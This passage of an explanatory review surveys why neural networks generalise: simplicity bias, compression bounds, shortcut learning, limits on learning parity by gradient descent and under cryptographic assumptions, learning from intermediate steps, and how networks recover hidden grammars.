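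Even a slightly weaker preference for simplicity matters because the number of functions grows quickly with complexity, with about 2^K functions at complexity K. If each has a probability proportional to 2^(−K), the two factors cancel and every level of complexity is equally likely. If the probability falls only as 2^(−0.8K), functions of complexity 100 are together 2¹⁶ = 65,536 times as likely as functions of complexity 20. A learner will then mostly find complicated functions that happen to fit.

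Drawing random weights until a network happens to fit the data produces much the same functions as gradient descent, so this bias comes largely from the network's design. Mingard and colleagues expect training to add further useful biases, which may matter a great deal in models such as GPT-4. Fink (2026), *Deep-layered machines have a built-in Occam's razor*, proves for one kind of layered machine that adding depth first moves the distribution of outputs towards one that favours short programs, and that further depth then reduces the outputs to constant "true" or "false".

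If networks and real data share this bias towards simplicity, networks should also work on kinds of data they were not designed for. Goldblum and colleagues tested this with tables of data on subjects such as ad clicks and flight delays. They arranged the columns of each table as the pixels of an image and trained convolutional networks, which were developed for photographs, on the result. The networks learned to predict the labels even though the columns have no meaningful spatial order, and compression bounds accounted for most of their accuracy. The group also found that GPT-3 assigns higher probability to number sequences that a short formula can generate, as do language models with random weights.

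### Simple in which language?

The length of a description depends on the language it is written in. Suppose a programming language has a built-in operation g that computes f₂ from the example above. Then f₂ takes one symbol to write, and f₁ becomes the longer expression g(x) − (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11).

The usual defence is that any general-purpose language can contain an interpreter for any other, so the lengths of the shortest descriptions in two languages never differ by more than the length of an interpreter, which is negligible for long enough data. Sterkenburg replies that this holds only if one fixes the languages first. For given data, one can find a language that makes the difference as large as one likes. For any chosen learning program, one can even define a language in which it counts as an approximation of Solomonoff induction. He therefore takes the findings of Mingard and colleagues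 to show that the networks' bias resembles one popular compression method and suits much real data. He thinks this is a starting point for asking which data the bias suits, and that Solomonoff's theory doesn't complete the explanation.

Sterkenburg and colleagues argue that the word "simplicity" obscures a difference between the classical theorem about small classes and the new explanation. The theorem does not assume that the world is simple, whereas the new explanation requires real data to follow the particular functions that networks favour. They consider two reasons why data might do so. The world itself may be simple, which they find hard to believe as a general claim. Or people may collect and organise data in ways that leave simple patterns in them, but that is less plausible for internet text, which developers use more or less as they find it.

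They apply the same criticism to compression bounds, which are tight only if a short hypothesis fits the data. This is correct, but anyone can check whether a particular network meets this condition by fixing the language before seeing the data and measuring the compressed file after training. A language with g built in would yield a good bound only if the data followed f₂ or something close to it. So the dependence on language doesn't weaken the guarantee for a network that has already been tested this way, but nobody can use the bound to explain in advance why the next data set will pass.

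Experiments also suggest that the bias of standard networks suits some problems better than others. In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) changed the activation function, the normally fixed operation that each unit applies to the weighted sum of its inputs. They let an outer round of training shape this function freely to maximise performance on data held back from the inner round.

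For classifying images, the search found activation functions much like those already in use, or unfamiliar ones that worked about equally well. The gains were large on other data. On 16 tables of real data, standard networks were generally worse than decision trees, an older method that splits data by a series of thresholds. Learned activation functions closed that gap by letting the network's output change more abruptly. On 22 arithmetic and similar tasks, one shared activation function raised average accuracy to 61.5%, compared with 19.9% for the usual function.

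One of these arithmetic tasks is to add two numbers and keep the remainder after division by 27. In an ordinary programming language, this takes one short line of code and is about as simple as a rule can be. Yet networks with the learned function mastered it about ten times faster than standard ones. Teney and colleagues measured complexity by how much a network's output varies along straight lines between data points. By that measure, standard networks prefer smooth functions, but a short program can compute a function that isn't smooth. The result also limits what we can conclude from the experiment with tables arranged as images, because doing better than chance on unfamiliar data doesn't make a method the best one for them.

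### When the simplest rule is a shortcut

Simplicity bias can also lead a network to a shortcut, a feature that predicts the answer in the training data but not in general. Teney and colleagues made images that each joined a handwritten digit to a CIFAR-10 photograph. In the training images, both halves indicated the correct class out of ten. In one set of test images, only the photograph did, and the digit was random. A standard network scored about 10% on these, no better than guessing, because it had relied exclusively on the digits, which are easier to tell apart. With a different activation function, the network relied more on the photographs, but with enough training it returned to the digits, the simpler feature.

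The compression bound doesn't protect against this, because the digit rule works well on new images from the training source and fails only when the source changes.

*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) uses description length to predict when a network will take a shortcut. A rule's total description length is the length of the rule itself plus the number of examples times its average loss. In the paper's example, a network has to separate waterbirds from land birds, and the background usually indicates the type of bird. Suppose that a rule about backgrounds takes 1,000 bits to describe and has a loss of 0.3 bits per image, while a rule about the birds themselves takes 10,000 bits and has a loss of 0.1. The background rule has the lower total up to 45,000 images, and the bird rule does beyond that.

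To test the theory, Marty and colleagues trained networks to decide whether a handwritten digit was smaller or greater than 5. The digit's colour was a simpler but less reliable clue than its shape, and the networks switched from colour to shape when they had more data. In another setting, the images carried highly informative watermarks, but these came in many patterns that a network had to memorise. The networks first relied on shape and switched to the watermarks once they had enough data. Across all settings, the predicted and actual switching points had a correlation of 0.976. With more data from the same source, a network can therefore stop using one shortcut and later learn a more complicated one.

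*A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* recommends favoring complex solutions over simple ones for hard problems. Vision took millions of years to evolve and has puzzled engineers for decades, so a trivial solution that appears to work is probably a shortcut. One of the paper's proposals is to detect shortcuts in the data by first training a deliberately small network. This is sensible advice for such problems, but it relies on knowing beforehand that a problem is hard, which is another assumption that doesn't come from the data.

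### Accessibility in place of simplicity

Ebtekar and colleagues agree that simplicity has no absolute meaning. Goldblum and colleagues say that real data has low complexity, and Ebtekar and colleagues ask what it is low relative to, and why. That question can't be settled by past successes, because the counting argument also applies to a series of past problems.

Ebtekar and colleagues propose replacing simplicity with accessibility, which depends on what a learner already has available. The text of *Hamlet* is long, but it is highly accessible to someone with an internet connection, who can fetch it with one short command. Ebtekar and colleagues call everything a learner can consult its information vantage point, and they define a version of Solomonoff induction in which programs may look things up there. If a more suitable programming language is available, a short program can fetch it,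 so the choice of the original language matters much less.

This restores a difference between f₁ and f₂. From our vantage point, a learner could settle on f₁ after seeing only f(4) = 4. To settle on f₂, it needs the numbers 4, 8 and 11, so it must see all three examples unless someone has built those numbers in.

Ebtekar and colleagues prove that, on any data, their method's total loss exceeds a rival's by at most a constant plus the information about the data that is in the rival's code but not in the vantage point. If a rival does much better, its code must therefore have contained such information from the start, and no small program can create it.

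The theorem guarantees a learner that does about as well as any predictor one could realistically have obtained. This is weaker than learning any distribution, because the predictions may still be inaccurate. If the data are random, the method fails, and so does every other method. The guarantee doesn't require assuming that the world is simple, but the method still needs unlimited computing time.

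How closely real networks approach it is uncertain, and Ebtekar and colleagues call the evidence preliminary. They cite a proof by Buzaglo and colleagues that a wide network with random weights is disproportionately likely to compute a function that a much narrower network could also compute. A narrow network is similar to a short program, but not equivalent to one. It is still unknown whether this bias extends to all short programs, and what it means for the training methods used in practice.

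## What gradient descent can and cannot find

Training may fail to find a rule even when the rule has a short description and fits in a small network. One theorem seems to contradict this. *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (Emmanuel Abbe and Colin Sandon, 2020) proves that if some algorithm can learn a class of yes-or-no functions from a polynomial number of examples in polynomial time, then stochastic gradient descent (SGD) can train a network of polynomial size to almost the same accuracy. SGD estimates each gradient from one example or a small batch, and the result holds even with some noise in the gradients.

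The theorem depends on initial weights that are far from random. They make the network act as a computer, with some parts for memory and others for computation, so that SGD training runs the other learning algorithm step by step. Choosing these weights doesn't require knowing the target function, but the network succeeds only because the algorithm it emulates does. According to the paper, there may be no practical reason to train a network this way. The theorem is mainly useful for showing that any proof that SGD fails where another algorithm succeeds needs a further assumption, such as ordinary random initial weights or large batches.

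### Why parity leaves almost nothing in the gradient

Suppose each input is a string of 100 random bits, and its label is the parity of the bits in a hidden set of positions. There are 161,700 possible sets of three positions and about 1.7 × 10¹³ possible sets of ten.

Any two different candidate parities agree on exactly half of all inputs. For example, the parity of bits 1, 2 and 3 matches the parity of bits 1, 2 and 4 only when bits 3 and 4 are equal. A guess with two of the three positions right does no better than chance, so a learner that improves by small steps gets no signal that it is close.

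The gradient shows the same thing. Let χ be the true parity, written as +1 for even and −1 for odd, let f be the network's output, and let g be the rate at which f changes with one particular weight. With squared error as the loss, the gradient for that weight is

2·E[f·g] − 2·E[χ·g],

where E is the average over all inputs. Only the second term depends on the hidden set. Because different parities are uncorrelated, the squares of their correlations with g can add up to no more than the average of g². If that average is 1 and there are N candidates, the typical correlation is at most about 1/√N. This is 0.0025 for sets of three and 0.00000024 for sets of ten. An average over M examples has a random error of about 1/√M, so detecting the signal takes on the order of N examples. That is easy for sets of three, but for sets of ten it means about 17 trillion examples.

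Linear algebra solves the same problem with very little data. Let sᵢ be 1 if position i belongs to the hidden set and 0 if it doesn't. Each example gives an equation. In a three-bit version, the label "odd" for 110 means that s₁ + s₂ is odd, "odd" for 011 means that s₂ + s₃ is odd, and "even" for 100 means that s₁ = 0. So s₂ = 1 and s₃ = 0, and the hidden set contains only position 2. For 100 bits, slightly more than 100 random examples are almost always enough, however large the set is. *Provable limitations of deep learning* (Abbe and Sandon, 2018) points out that SGD keeps no explicit record of earlier examples, so it can't combine equations in any obvious way.

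### Measuring how little the candidates have in common

Abbe and Sandon generalise from parity with a quantity they call cross-predictability. Draw two functions F and F′ independently from the class, with outputs of +1 or −1, and compute

CP = E over F, F′ of (E over X of F(X)·F′(X))².

The inner average is the correlation between the two functions on a random input X. If the class has only one member, CP is 1. For parities of a given size, the inner average is 1 if both draws give the same set and 0 otherwise, so CP is 1/N.

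The 2020 paper proves that, whatever the initial weights,

error ≥ 1/2 − (J/σ) × (1/m + CP)^(1/4).

Here m is the number of examples in each batch, and σ is the size of the random noise in the gradients. J is the total length of the steps that training would take, on average, if the labels were random. If J/σ is 100 and the hidden set has ten members, the error is at least 45% when gradients are averaged over the whole distribution, so that 1/m vanishes. The bound cannot guarantee any error with one example per batch, because the universality theorem covers that case. With these figures, it guarantees nothing until batches exceed 1.6 billion examples, so the theorem is mainly about gradient descent in its idealised form.

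The noise condition is mild, because for parities an exponentially small amount of noise is enough. Without any noise, the distant decimal places of the gradient would still contain the answer.

High cross-predictability doesn't guarantee success either. In one of Abbe and Sandon's examples, the target function is the constant +1 with probability 1/ln n, the constant −1 with the same probability, and a completely random function otherwise. For n = 100, the cross-predictability is about 0.19, but 57% of the time the function is random and has no pattern to learn.

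### Ordinary random weights

Abbe and Sandon also tested parity on a real network. They made 13 by 13 grids of squares, coloured each square black or white at random, and labelled each image by whether its number of black squares was even. A network with three hidden layers of 128 units fitted its 1,000 training images but did no better than guessing on new ones. Linear algebra can solve the same problem with slightly more than 169 examples.

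The experiment is weaker evidence than it looks, because the label depended on all 169 squares. Only one parity does, so the argument from many candidates doesn't apply. In *On the non-universality of deep learning*, Abbe and Boix-Adserà (2022) later showed which functions of d bits a fully connected network with random, symmetric initial weights can learn by noisy gradient descent. Such a network can do noticeably better than a constant guess if and only if the function correlates noticeably with the parity of either very few bits or nearly all of them. Two layers are enough in those cases, and adding more doesn't make other functions learnable.

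For SGD, they proved a conditional result about a single simple function. The inputs are d numbers, each +1 or −1, and the label is the remainder when their sum is divided by 8, with random noise added. If a problem called learning parity with noise is hard, SGD can't train a fully connected network with ordinary Gaussian weights to compute this remainder in polynomial time.

The proof uses a symmetry. If we flip the sign of some inputs throughout the data, and of every initial weight attached to them, the network computes the same outputs as before, and the flipped weights were just as likely to be drawn as the original ones. So if training can learn the original function, it can also learn any of the 2^d versions in which a hidden set of inputs has the opposite sign. A learner that could learn all of these could also solve the parity problem.

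The remainder can be computed with one short line of code, while a typical version with flipped signs needs about d more bits to list the flips. The two are equally hard for this type of network to learn, which limits what a simplicity bias can explain.

The cryptographic problem is the same as the parity problem above, except that some labels are wrong. Linear algebra then fails because adding equations also adds up their errors. If 10% of the labels are wrong, a single label has a correlation of 0.8 with the truth, but the sum of 50 equations has a correlation of only 0.8⁵⁰, or about 0.000014. An algorithm by Blum, Kalai and Wasserman searches an enormous pool of examples for small groups whose sum isolates one unknown. *Strongly Refuting Semirandom Linear Systems in Subexponential Time* (2026) explains that the number of examples this algorithm needs grows like 2 to the power n/log n,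 up to a constant in the exponent, which is slower than 2ⁿ but far faster than any polynomial.

### Rules that no efficient learner can find

A better training method can't get around every such limit. Goldreich, Goldwasser and Micali proved in 1986 that, if one-way functions (functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse) exist, no efficient algorithm can learn all circuits of a certain polynomial size from examples. As Danhofer and colleagues stress, the result holds however the learner represents its hypotheses, so a different network design wouldn't help.

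The proof builds functions that a short program can compute using a secret key. No efficient test can tell their outputs from coin tosses without that key. An efficient learner that predicted new outputs better than chance without the key would be such a test, so it can't exist.

The examples may nevertheless contain all the necessary information. Suppose the program is public and only a 128-bit key is secret. By the compression bound, any key that fits 10,000 random examples has a true error of at most about 7%, with 99% probability. A learner with unlimited computing time could try all 2¹²⁸ keys. The real learner has no feasible way to search them, and more data of the same kind doesn't provide one.

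These functions also produce distributions that nobody can learn efficiently. A source that prints a random input followed by the function's output is easy to simulate, but no feasible training method can give a next-token model the right probabilities for that output.

Such failures also occur with sources that were not built for secrecy. Chen, Li and Li (2022), in *Learning (Very) Simple Generative Models Is Hard*, found them in extremely small generative networks. These networks pass Gaussian noise, meaning random numbers from a bell curve, through one hidden layer. Each output combines only about log d/log log d hidden units, where d is the number of noise inputs.

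In their construction, the output is ordinary Gaussian noise in every direction except one. Along that hidden direction the distribution is very different, but its mean, variance and many higher moments almost match those of a Gaussian. As with parity, there are a great many candidate directions, and a test of the wrong one is likely to find nothing unusual.

Chen and colleagues proved that no polynomial-time "statistical query" algorithm can learn these distributions. Such an algorithm obtains averages over the distribution with limited precision and never handles individual examples. Almost all popular learning methods fit this description, but solving parity with linear algebra does not, so the proof does not rule out a specialised method. It is still a direct counterexample to the claim that a large family of ordinary methods can learn "any distribution of data". They conclude that a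 theory of why generative models work on real data will probably need strong assumptions about the source of the data.

### The assumptions after the cryptographic results of 2026

Three of these limits restrict the learner and so need no unproven assumption: the bound for large batches, the list of functions that fully connected networks can learn by noisy gradient descent, and the result on small generative networks. The SGD result about remainders and the 1986 theorem depend on unproven cryptographic assumptions.

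On 30 November 2026, Anthropic released four papers on lattice problems, which underlie the newest encryption standards. The main paper gives a faster quantum algorithm for structured lattices at very large key sizes, according to the company's statement, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Says It Found A Theoretical Way To Crack Encryption* (2026). In NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026), independent researchers say the attack would need a quantum computer with more atoms than the observable universe.

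Learning parity with noise is closely related to one of these problems, learning with errors. According to *Quantum approaches to learning parity with noise* (2026), both require solving linear equations with random errors, but learning with errors uses remainders after division by a number larger than 2. The new attack exploits extra structure that random parity equations lack, and Anthropic's other three papers raised its confidence in unstructured lattices. *Near Optimal Algorithms for Noisy k-XOR under Low-Degree Heuristic* (2026) reports that researchers widely conjecture that standard learning parity with noise is hard even when only about one label in √n is wrong.

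*Decoding Balanced Linear Codes With Preprocessing* (2025) shows one exception at still lower noise. If about (log n)² labels in every n are wrong and the set of inputs stays fixed, an attacker can prepare an aid for those inputs and then use it to solve the problem. The preparation is not efficient, so this doesn't give an efficient learner for fresh random examples.

In December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic jointly disclosed weaknesses in the mathematics of some cryptography that protects the internet. They didn't name the affected schemes, but wrote that the newest standards don't share the weaknesses. The disclosure could affect arguments that rely on one particular problem being hard, such as the one about a source that prints a product of two primes before the primes themselves. The 1986 theorem is much less vulnerable because it requires only that some one-way function exists, and many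 candidates remain.

### Worst cases and ordinary data

Danhofer and colleagues reply that these results describe worst cases. Even if no algorithm can efficiently learn all circuits of a given size, many useful kinds of circuit could still be learned efficiently, and networks do learn many high-dimensional tasks. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) makes the same point about such hardness theorems. Without assumptions about the data, large classes of networks can encode cryptographic problems, but this doesn't mean that practical networks are unlearnable.

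Abbe and Sandon explain why photographs should be easier to learn than parity. The objects in a photograph correlate with whether it was taken outdoors, which correlates with whether the top left pixel is sky blue. A network with random weights is likely to compute something that correlates slightly with that pixel's colour. Small changes to the weights can strengthen this correlation, and the network can then build on it. The explanation is plausible, but it narrows the claim to data whose underlying rules produce simple correlations like these.

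Staircase functions make the idea exact. With inputs of +1 and −1, where multiplication computes parity, an example is

f(x) = x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃.

The first term gives x₁ a correlation with the output that gradient descent can detect. Once the network computes x₁, there are only 99 products of x₁ with another input to search for x₁x₂, and then 98 more to search for x₁x₂x₃. Including the 100 single inputs, that makes 297 candidates, compared with 161,700 for the last term alone. A staircase with ten steps has 955 candidates, compared with 17 trillion for its last term alone. This count is only a rough picture of training, but Danhofer and colleagues cite a 2021 proof that SGD can learn such functions in polynomial time, one layer at a time, in specially designed networks.

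The steps don't have to be this regular. A function has the merged-staircase property if its terms can be ordered so that each introduces at most one new variable. Earlier work found that, for one idealised type of two-layer network, this property nearly determines which functions of a few relevant inputs SGD can learn from a number of examples proportional to the total number of inputs. Abbe and Boix-Adserà proved that the property is also necessary for noisy gradient descent in a wider range of networks. If the first nine terms of the ten-step staircase are removed, only a parity of ten bits remains, with no simpler terms to learn first.

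### Data that include the intermediate steps

Another reply is to change the data. Suppose that, for the hidden parity of 100 bits, each training example also gives the running parity after every position. When bit 17 is a one, the running parity changes there if and only if position 17 is in the hidden set. The learner can therefore test each of the 100 positions separately instead of searching through trillions of sets. Ten random examples have a 99.9% chance of including one where a given bit is a one, which is enough to decide that position.

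Malach (2023), in *Auto-Regressive Next-Token Predictors are Universal Learners*, proved the general result for efficiently computable functions that Poggio adapted. Even a linear next-token predictor is enough. It predicts each intermediate token and then uses it as an input for later predictions, so no single step has to be difficult. Malach also counted how many intermediate tokens a task needs. For parity, a number proportional to log n is enough if the predictor can handle more complicated steps. In his experiments, a network with 775 million weights learned to multiply two four-digit numbers from worked solutions. It had no attention, the mechanism most language models use to combine information across tokens, and it did about as well as Goat, a 7-billion-weight language model that other researchers had trained specifically for arithmetic.

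Malach's construction could use different weights for each step, whereas a real language model reuses the same ones. Magen, Joshi and Vardi (2026), in *The Surprising Expressivity of a Single Neuron with Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought*, removed this difference by proving that a single unit, applied repeatedly to its own output, can reproduce any circuit of s units in a number of steps proportional to s². An efficient algorithm can learn such a unit for any polynomial-time program from complete step-by-step records, but learning it from the final answers alone is infeasible if one-way functions exist.

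They also recorded the internal values of a convolutional network as it classified CIFAR-10 photographs and trained one unit on these records. The unit gave the same answer as the network on about 99% of test images. This shows how much the steps help, but the records came from a network that had already learned the task.

Ordinary text contains explanations by many people who work in different ways. Worked steps from one consistent source can make learning easy, but steps from a mixture of sources won't necessarily do so. *Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers* (2026) uses cryptographic arguments to study whether learning from such a mixture can be hard.

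According to the theorems about intermediate steps, a simple learner can acquire any efficient program if the data include the steps the program goes through. This is a different claim from being able to learn any distribution of data. Writing such data usually requires already knowing the program, but some natural data include intermediate states even when nobody knows the rule that produces them. Hourly records of a planet's position are one example. A list of protein sequences and their final shapes, however, omits the intermediate stages of folding.

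## How a network can recover a hidden grammar from examples

Ordinary text rarely marks the phrases from which a grammar would build a sentence. But the grammar affects how often words occur together, and a series of papers, mostly by physicists, explains how a network can infer the rules from these frequencies.

A context-free grammar consists of visible symbols, hidden symbols and rules. Each rule replaces one hidden symbol with a short string, regardless of the symbols around it. In English, one rule might replace "sentence" with "noun phrase, verb phrase", and another might replace "noun phrase" with "the dog". A probabilistic context-free grammar also gives each rule a probability, and the probabilities of each hidden symbol's rules add up to 1. To generate a sentence, a program begins with a start symbol and applies randomly chosen rules until only visible symbols remain.

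Grammars of this kind are hard to analyse in general, so *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues, 2023) introduced a simplified family called the random hierarchy model. It has L levels of rules, v symbols at each level and m equally likely rules for each symbol. Every rule replaces a symbol with s symbols from the next level down, so every sentence has s^L letters. A program draws the rules at random while ensuring that no two symbols can produce the same string. The top symbol is the label, which the network has to predict from the sentence alone, much as an image classifier predicts the object in a photograph.

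### A grammar with ten rules

A very small grammar of this type has two labels, three hidden symbols (A, B and C) and three visible letters (x, y and z):

| Symbol | Can become |
|---|---|
| Class 1 | AB or BC |
| Class 2 | BA or CB |
| A | xy or zx |
| B | yy or xz |
| C | yx or zz |

A coin toss decides whether a sentence of class 1 starts as AB or BC. If it picks BC, a second toss might replace B with xz and a third might replace C with yx, which gives xzyx. Each class has 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 sentences, so the grammar allows 16 of the 81 possible four-letter strings.

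A learner sees only sentences and their labels. It can still count how often each pair of letters begins a sentence of class 1:

| First two letters | Share of these sentences in class 1 |
|---|---|
| xy or zx | 100% |
| yy or xz | 50% |
| yx or zz | 0% |

The three rows are the three hidden symbols. Strings from the same symbol, which Cagnetta and colleagues call synonyms, must have the same share, because the label influences the letters only through that symbol. Once the learner has grouped the synonyms, it can rewrite each sentence as two symbols instead of four letters, and only four combinations remain to be learned. If it has seen xyyy, it can then classify zxxz correctly without having seen it, since both are AB. In a grammar with more levels, the learner repeats the procedure on the rewritten sentences. It has then recovered the rules, except that its names for the hidden symbols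 are arbitrary.

Gradient descent can do this counting. Cagnetta and colleagues analysed a two-layer network that receives one short string from each sentence, with a separate input for every possible string. In the first training step, a unit's weight for a string changes in proportion to

Σ over labels α of a_α × [share of examples with the string and label α − (1/n_c) × share of examples with the string],

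where n_c is the number of labels and a_α is the unit's fixed weight for label α. Only the counts depend on the string, so with enough data synonyms get the same change and the network treats them alike.

To test whether deep networks also group synonyms, the researchers swapped strings for their synonyms and measured how much the activity inside trained networks changed. From the second layer on, the activity became insensitive to swaps at the lowest level of the grammar. This insensitivity appeared with the same amount of training data that the networks needed to begin classifying new sentences correctly.

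### How many examples it takes

The shares in the table are exact, but a learner has to estimate them from a finite sample. The number of examples needed is roughly the number at which real differences between hidden symbols stand out from random error:

P* ≈ n_c × m^L.

For a grammar with eight labels, eight symbols per level, eight rules per symbol, two symbols per rule and three levels, the formula gives 8 × 8³ = 4,096 examples. There are 64 possible pairs of letters, so a given pair appears at a given position with a given label about 4,096/(64 × 8) = 8 times. A count of 8 has a random error of about √8 ≈ 2.8, or 35% of the count.

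The real differences are about as large as the random error. For each label, 8³ = 512 sequences of rule choices lead to the pair at that position, an average of 8 for each of the 64 pairs. Because the rules are random, the number per pair also varies by about √8. With far fewer examples, the random error would hide these differences.

With the same settings and other numbers of levels, the formula gives:

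| Levels | Letters per sentence | Possible sentences | Examples needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 4,096 | 512 |
| 3 | 8 | 17 million | 4,096 |
| 4 | 16 | 2.8 × 10¹⁴ | 32,768 |
| 5 | 32 | 7.9 × 10²⁸ | 262,144 |

Each extra level squares the number of possible sentences but multiplies the number of examples by only eight.

In experiments, networks with more layers than the grammar has levels followed the formula closely. Two-layer networks needed a large fraction of all possible sentences. Deep networks had the same problem when the group set them up so that their internal features barely changed during training, so depth alone wasn't enough.

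### Rules that leave no trace

A small change to the ten-rule grammar makes this method fail. If class 1 can also become CA and class 2 can also become AC, then A, B and C each begin a third of the sentences in both classes, so every row of the table of shares is 50%. Counting letter pairs against labels no longer reveals the groups, even though the rules are hardly longer and anyone who knew the groups could still classify every sentence.

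Cagnetta and colleagues tested this on a larger scale by choosing rules that made every string, at every level, equally common under every label, of which parity is the smallest case. They trained deep convolutional networks whose connections matched the grammar's tree. Even when trained on more than 90% of all possible sentences, the networks did little better than guessing on the rest, particularly when there were more than two symbols per level.

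A hierarchy of short rules is easy to represent, but for a network to learn the rules from examples, the lower levels must also correlate with what it is trained to predict. Random rules almost always produce such correlations by chance. Natural data plausibly have them too, since nobody designed language to hide its grammar, but this is an assumption that doesn't follow from the theory.

### From labels to text

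Language models learn without labels, and the modified grammar shows how this can help. After xy or zx, the third letter is y half of the time. After yy or xz it is most often z, and after yx or zz it is most often x. A learner that predicts the next letter can therefore find the three groups even though the labels are no use. (This wouldn't have rescued the networks in the experiment, because there every string of letters was a valid sentence, so earlier letters carried no information about later ones.)

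In *Towards a theory of how the structure of language is acquired*, Cagnetta and Wyart (2024) worked out how networks can recover a hidden grammar by learning to predict the last symbol of a sentence. Two symbols correlate strongly if the same low-level rule produced them, and more weakly the further up the tree their common ancestor is. With a small training set, the network can detect only the strongest correlations, which are enough to find the lowest hidden symbols. With more data, it can distinguish weaker correlations from noise and find symbols higher up. As the training set grew, the networks' loss fell in steps, close to the sizes at which the theory predicted that each new range of correlations would become detectable.

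The number of examples also depends on the type of network. *Scaling Laws and Representation Learning in Simple Hierarchical Languages* (Cagnetta, Favero and colleagues, 2025) compares convolutional networks with transformers, the attention-based design that most language models use. It predicts that a transformer needs about v × m^(2ℓ+1) examples to recover the lowest ℓ levels of hidden symbols, and a convolutional network about v × m^(ℓ+2), where v is the number of symbols and m is the number of rules per symbol. With 16 symbols, four rules per symbol and three levels, the formulas give 262,144 examples for the transformer and 16,384 for the convolutional network. The measured losses fell at the predicted rates.

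The convolutional network learns faster because it shares weights, so a rule it learns in one place applies everywhere. When the group removed the sharing but kept the local connections, the later stages of learning slowed to the transformer's rate. However, these convolutional networks also had filters that exactly fitted the tree, which nobody could arrange for real sentences.

Diffusion models learn the same grammars from the bottom up. Favero, Sclocchi and colleagues (2025), in *How compositional generalization and creativity improve as diffusion models are trained*, generated 1,024 sentences from each trained model and checked them against the rules level by level. The number of examples needed to satisfy the rules at level ℓ grew as m^(ℓ+1). With too little data, a model produced the equivalent of xyzx in the small grammar, where xy and zx are both valid pairs but no rule allows AA.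 (The group stopped training early to keep the models from memorising their data.)

Models trained on real data showed a similar order. A text diffusion model trained on web pages produced a jumble of words after 10⁸ tokens, phrases that made sense locally after 10⁹, and longer coherent passages after 10¹⁰. In an image model, textures appeared first, then parts of objects, then whole scenes.

### Sentences without a fixed tree

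In the random hierarchy model, the first two letters always belong together, as do the next two, but a learner of English has to work out where each phrase begins and ends, and the same words can be grouped in more than one way. "The complex houses" can refer to complicated buildings, or "complex" can be a noun and "houses" its verb.

In *Deep Networks Learn to Parse Uniform-Depth Context-Free Languages from Local Statistics*, Parley, Cagnetta and Wyart (2026) removed the fixed tree by letting each symbol produce either two or three symbols. A grammar with L levels then produces sentences of between 2^L and 3^L letters, and the number of possible trees for a typical sentence grows exponentially with its length.

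They designed an algorithm that still recovers the rules:

1. Measure how every pair and every triple of neighbouring letters correlates with the label, averaged over all positions.
2. Keep the pairs with strong correlations and group those whose correlations have the same pattern. Pairs that straddle two phrases have much weaker correlations when there are many symbols.
3. Subtract from each triple the correlation that comes only from the pairs inside it, then assign the remaining strong triples to the groups.
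4. Mark every place in each sentence where a group could fit, and repeat one level up.

If each symbol has m₂ rules that produce pairs and m₃ that produce triples, and a pair rule is chosen with probability p₂, the predicted number of examples is

P* ≈ (2/p₂²)^(L−1) × v × m₃ × m₂^(L−1).

Suppose a grammar has three levels with 16 symbols each, allows a quarter of all pairs and triples (so m₂ = 4 and m₃ = 64), and has p₂ = 1/2. The formula then gives about one million examples, while the grammar has about 8 × 10²⁴ possible derivations.

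Parley and colleagues conjectured that deep networks need the same number, up to a constant factor. They trained convolutional networks on grammars with low, medium and high ambiguity, and in each case the learning curves for different vocabulary sizes coincided when they divided the amount of data by P*. In the most ambiguous grammars, where even a perfect parser can't always determine the label, the networks approached the lowest possible loss. Transformers also followed the prediction in the low-ambiguity grammars the group tested them on, but with three levels they needed more data than convolutional networks. A network with separate built-in filters for pairs and triples needed far less data than either.

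The algorithm provably finds the rules when the vocabulary is very large, but the evidence that gradient descent does something similar is that the curves match.

*Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining* (Ren, Dandi and colleagues, 2026) proves that, for the original model with a fixed tree, gradient descent can train a deep convolutional network to learn the grammar. This takes about m^L labelled examples, apart from smaller factors, and a polynomial number of steps. Training proceeds one layer at a time, starting with the layer nearest the letters. Each layer learns to estimate the probability of each label given a single string. These estimates are nearly equal for synonyms, so the next layer can use them in place of the hidden symbols.

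The proof assumes that the network's designer knows how many symbols each rule produces. It also assumes that strings from different hidden symbols have measurably different label probabilities. This second condition excludes the grammars without correlations, and Ren and colleagues showed that suitably random rules satisfy it with high probability. In practice, people train all layers together, which the proof doesn't cover. Nobody has proved that shallow networks need exponentially more data.

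### Predicting hidden symbols instead of letters

Higher levels need more data because the network always predicts a letter or a label, and each rule between a hidden symbol and that target weakens the correlation between them. In *Learn from your own latents and not from tokens*, Korchinski, Favero and Wyart (2026) considered a network that predicts its own internal representations instead. Once it has found the lowest hidden symbols, it predicts those from their neighbours, which reveals the next level, and it repeats this process up the hierarchy. The number of rules between a hidden symbol and its target then stays the same at every level.

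They proved that a grouping algorithm of this kind recovers every hidden level below the top from about v × m³ examples, up to logarithmic factors, regardless of the number of levels. Learning from letters takes about v × m^(L+1). With 16 symbols (v), eight rules per symbol (m) and four levels (L), the grouping algorithm needs about 8,192 examples, while learning from letters needs about 524,288. With ten levels, the grouping algorithm still needs about 8,192, but learning from letters needs about 137 billion.

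A training method called data2vec appears to do this already. It hides part of the input from a network and trains the network to predict the internal activity of a slowly updated copy of itself, which receives the whole input. On four-level grammars, the amount of data it needed grew roughly as m³, while the amount needed by transformers of the same size that predicted the hidden letters followed the steeper formula. Korchinski and colleagues suggest that this could help explain why leading language models need over 100,000 times as many words as a child. They haven't tested this on natural language, and recommend comparing data2vec with next-token prediction on varying amounts of text.

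### How far language and images resemble these grammars

Real text shares at least one statistical property with the model. Cagnetta and Wyart found that in the text of Shakespeare's plays, the correlation between two characters, such as letters or spaces, falls as a power of the distance between them, with an exponent of about 1.4. By their theory, the length of context that a network can use should grow as the amount of data to the power 1/2.8, so doubling the context takes about seven times as much text. Networks limited to a short context stopped improving at about the predicted amount of data, and the same held for Wikipedia articles.

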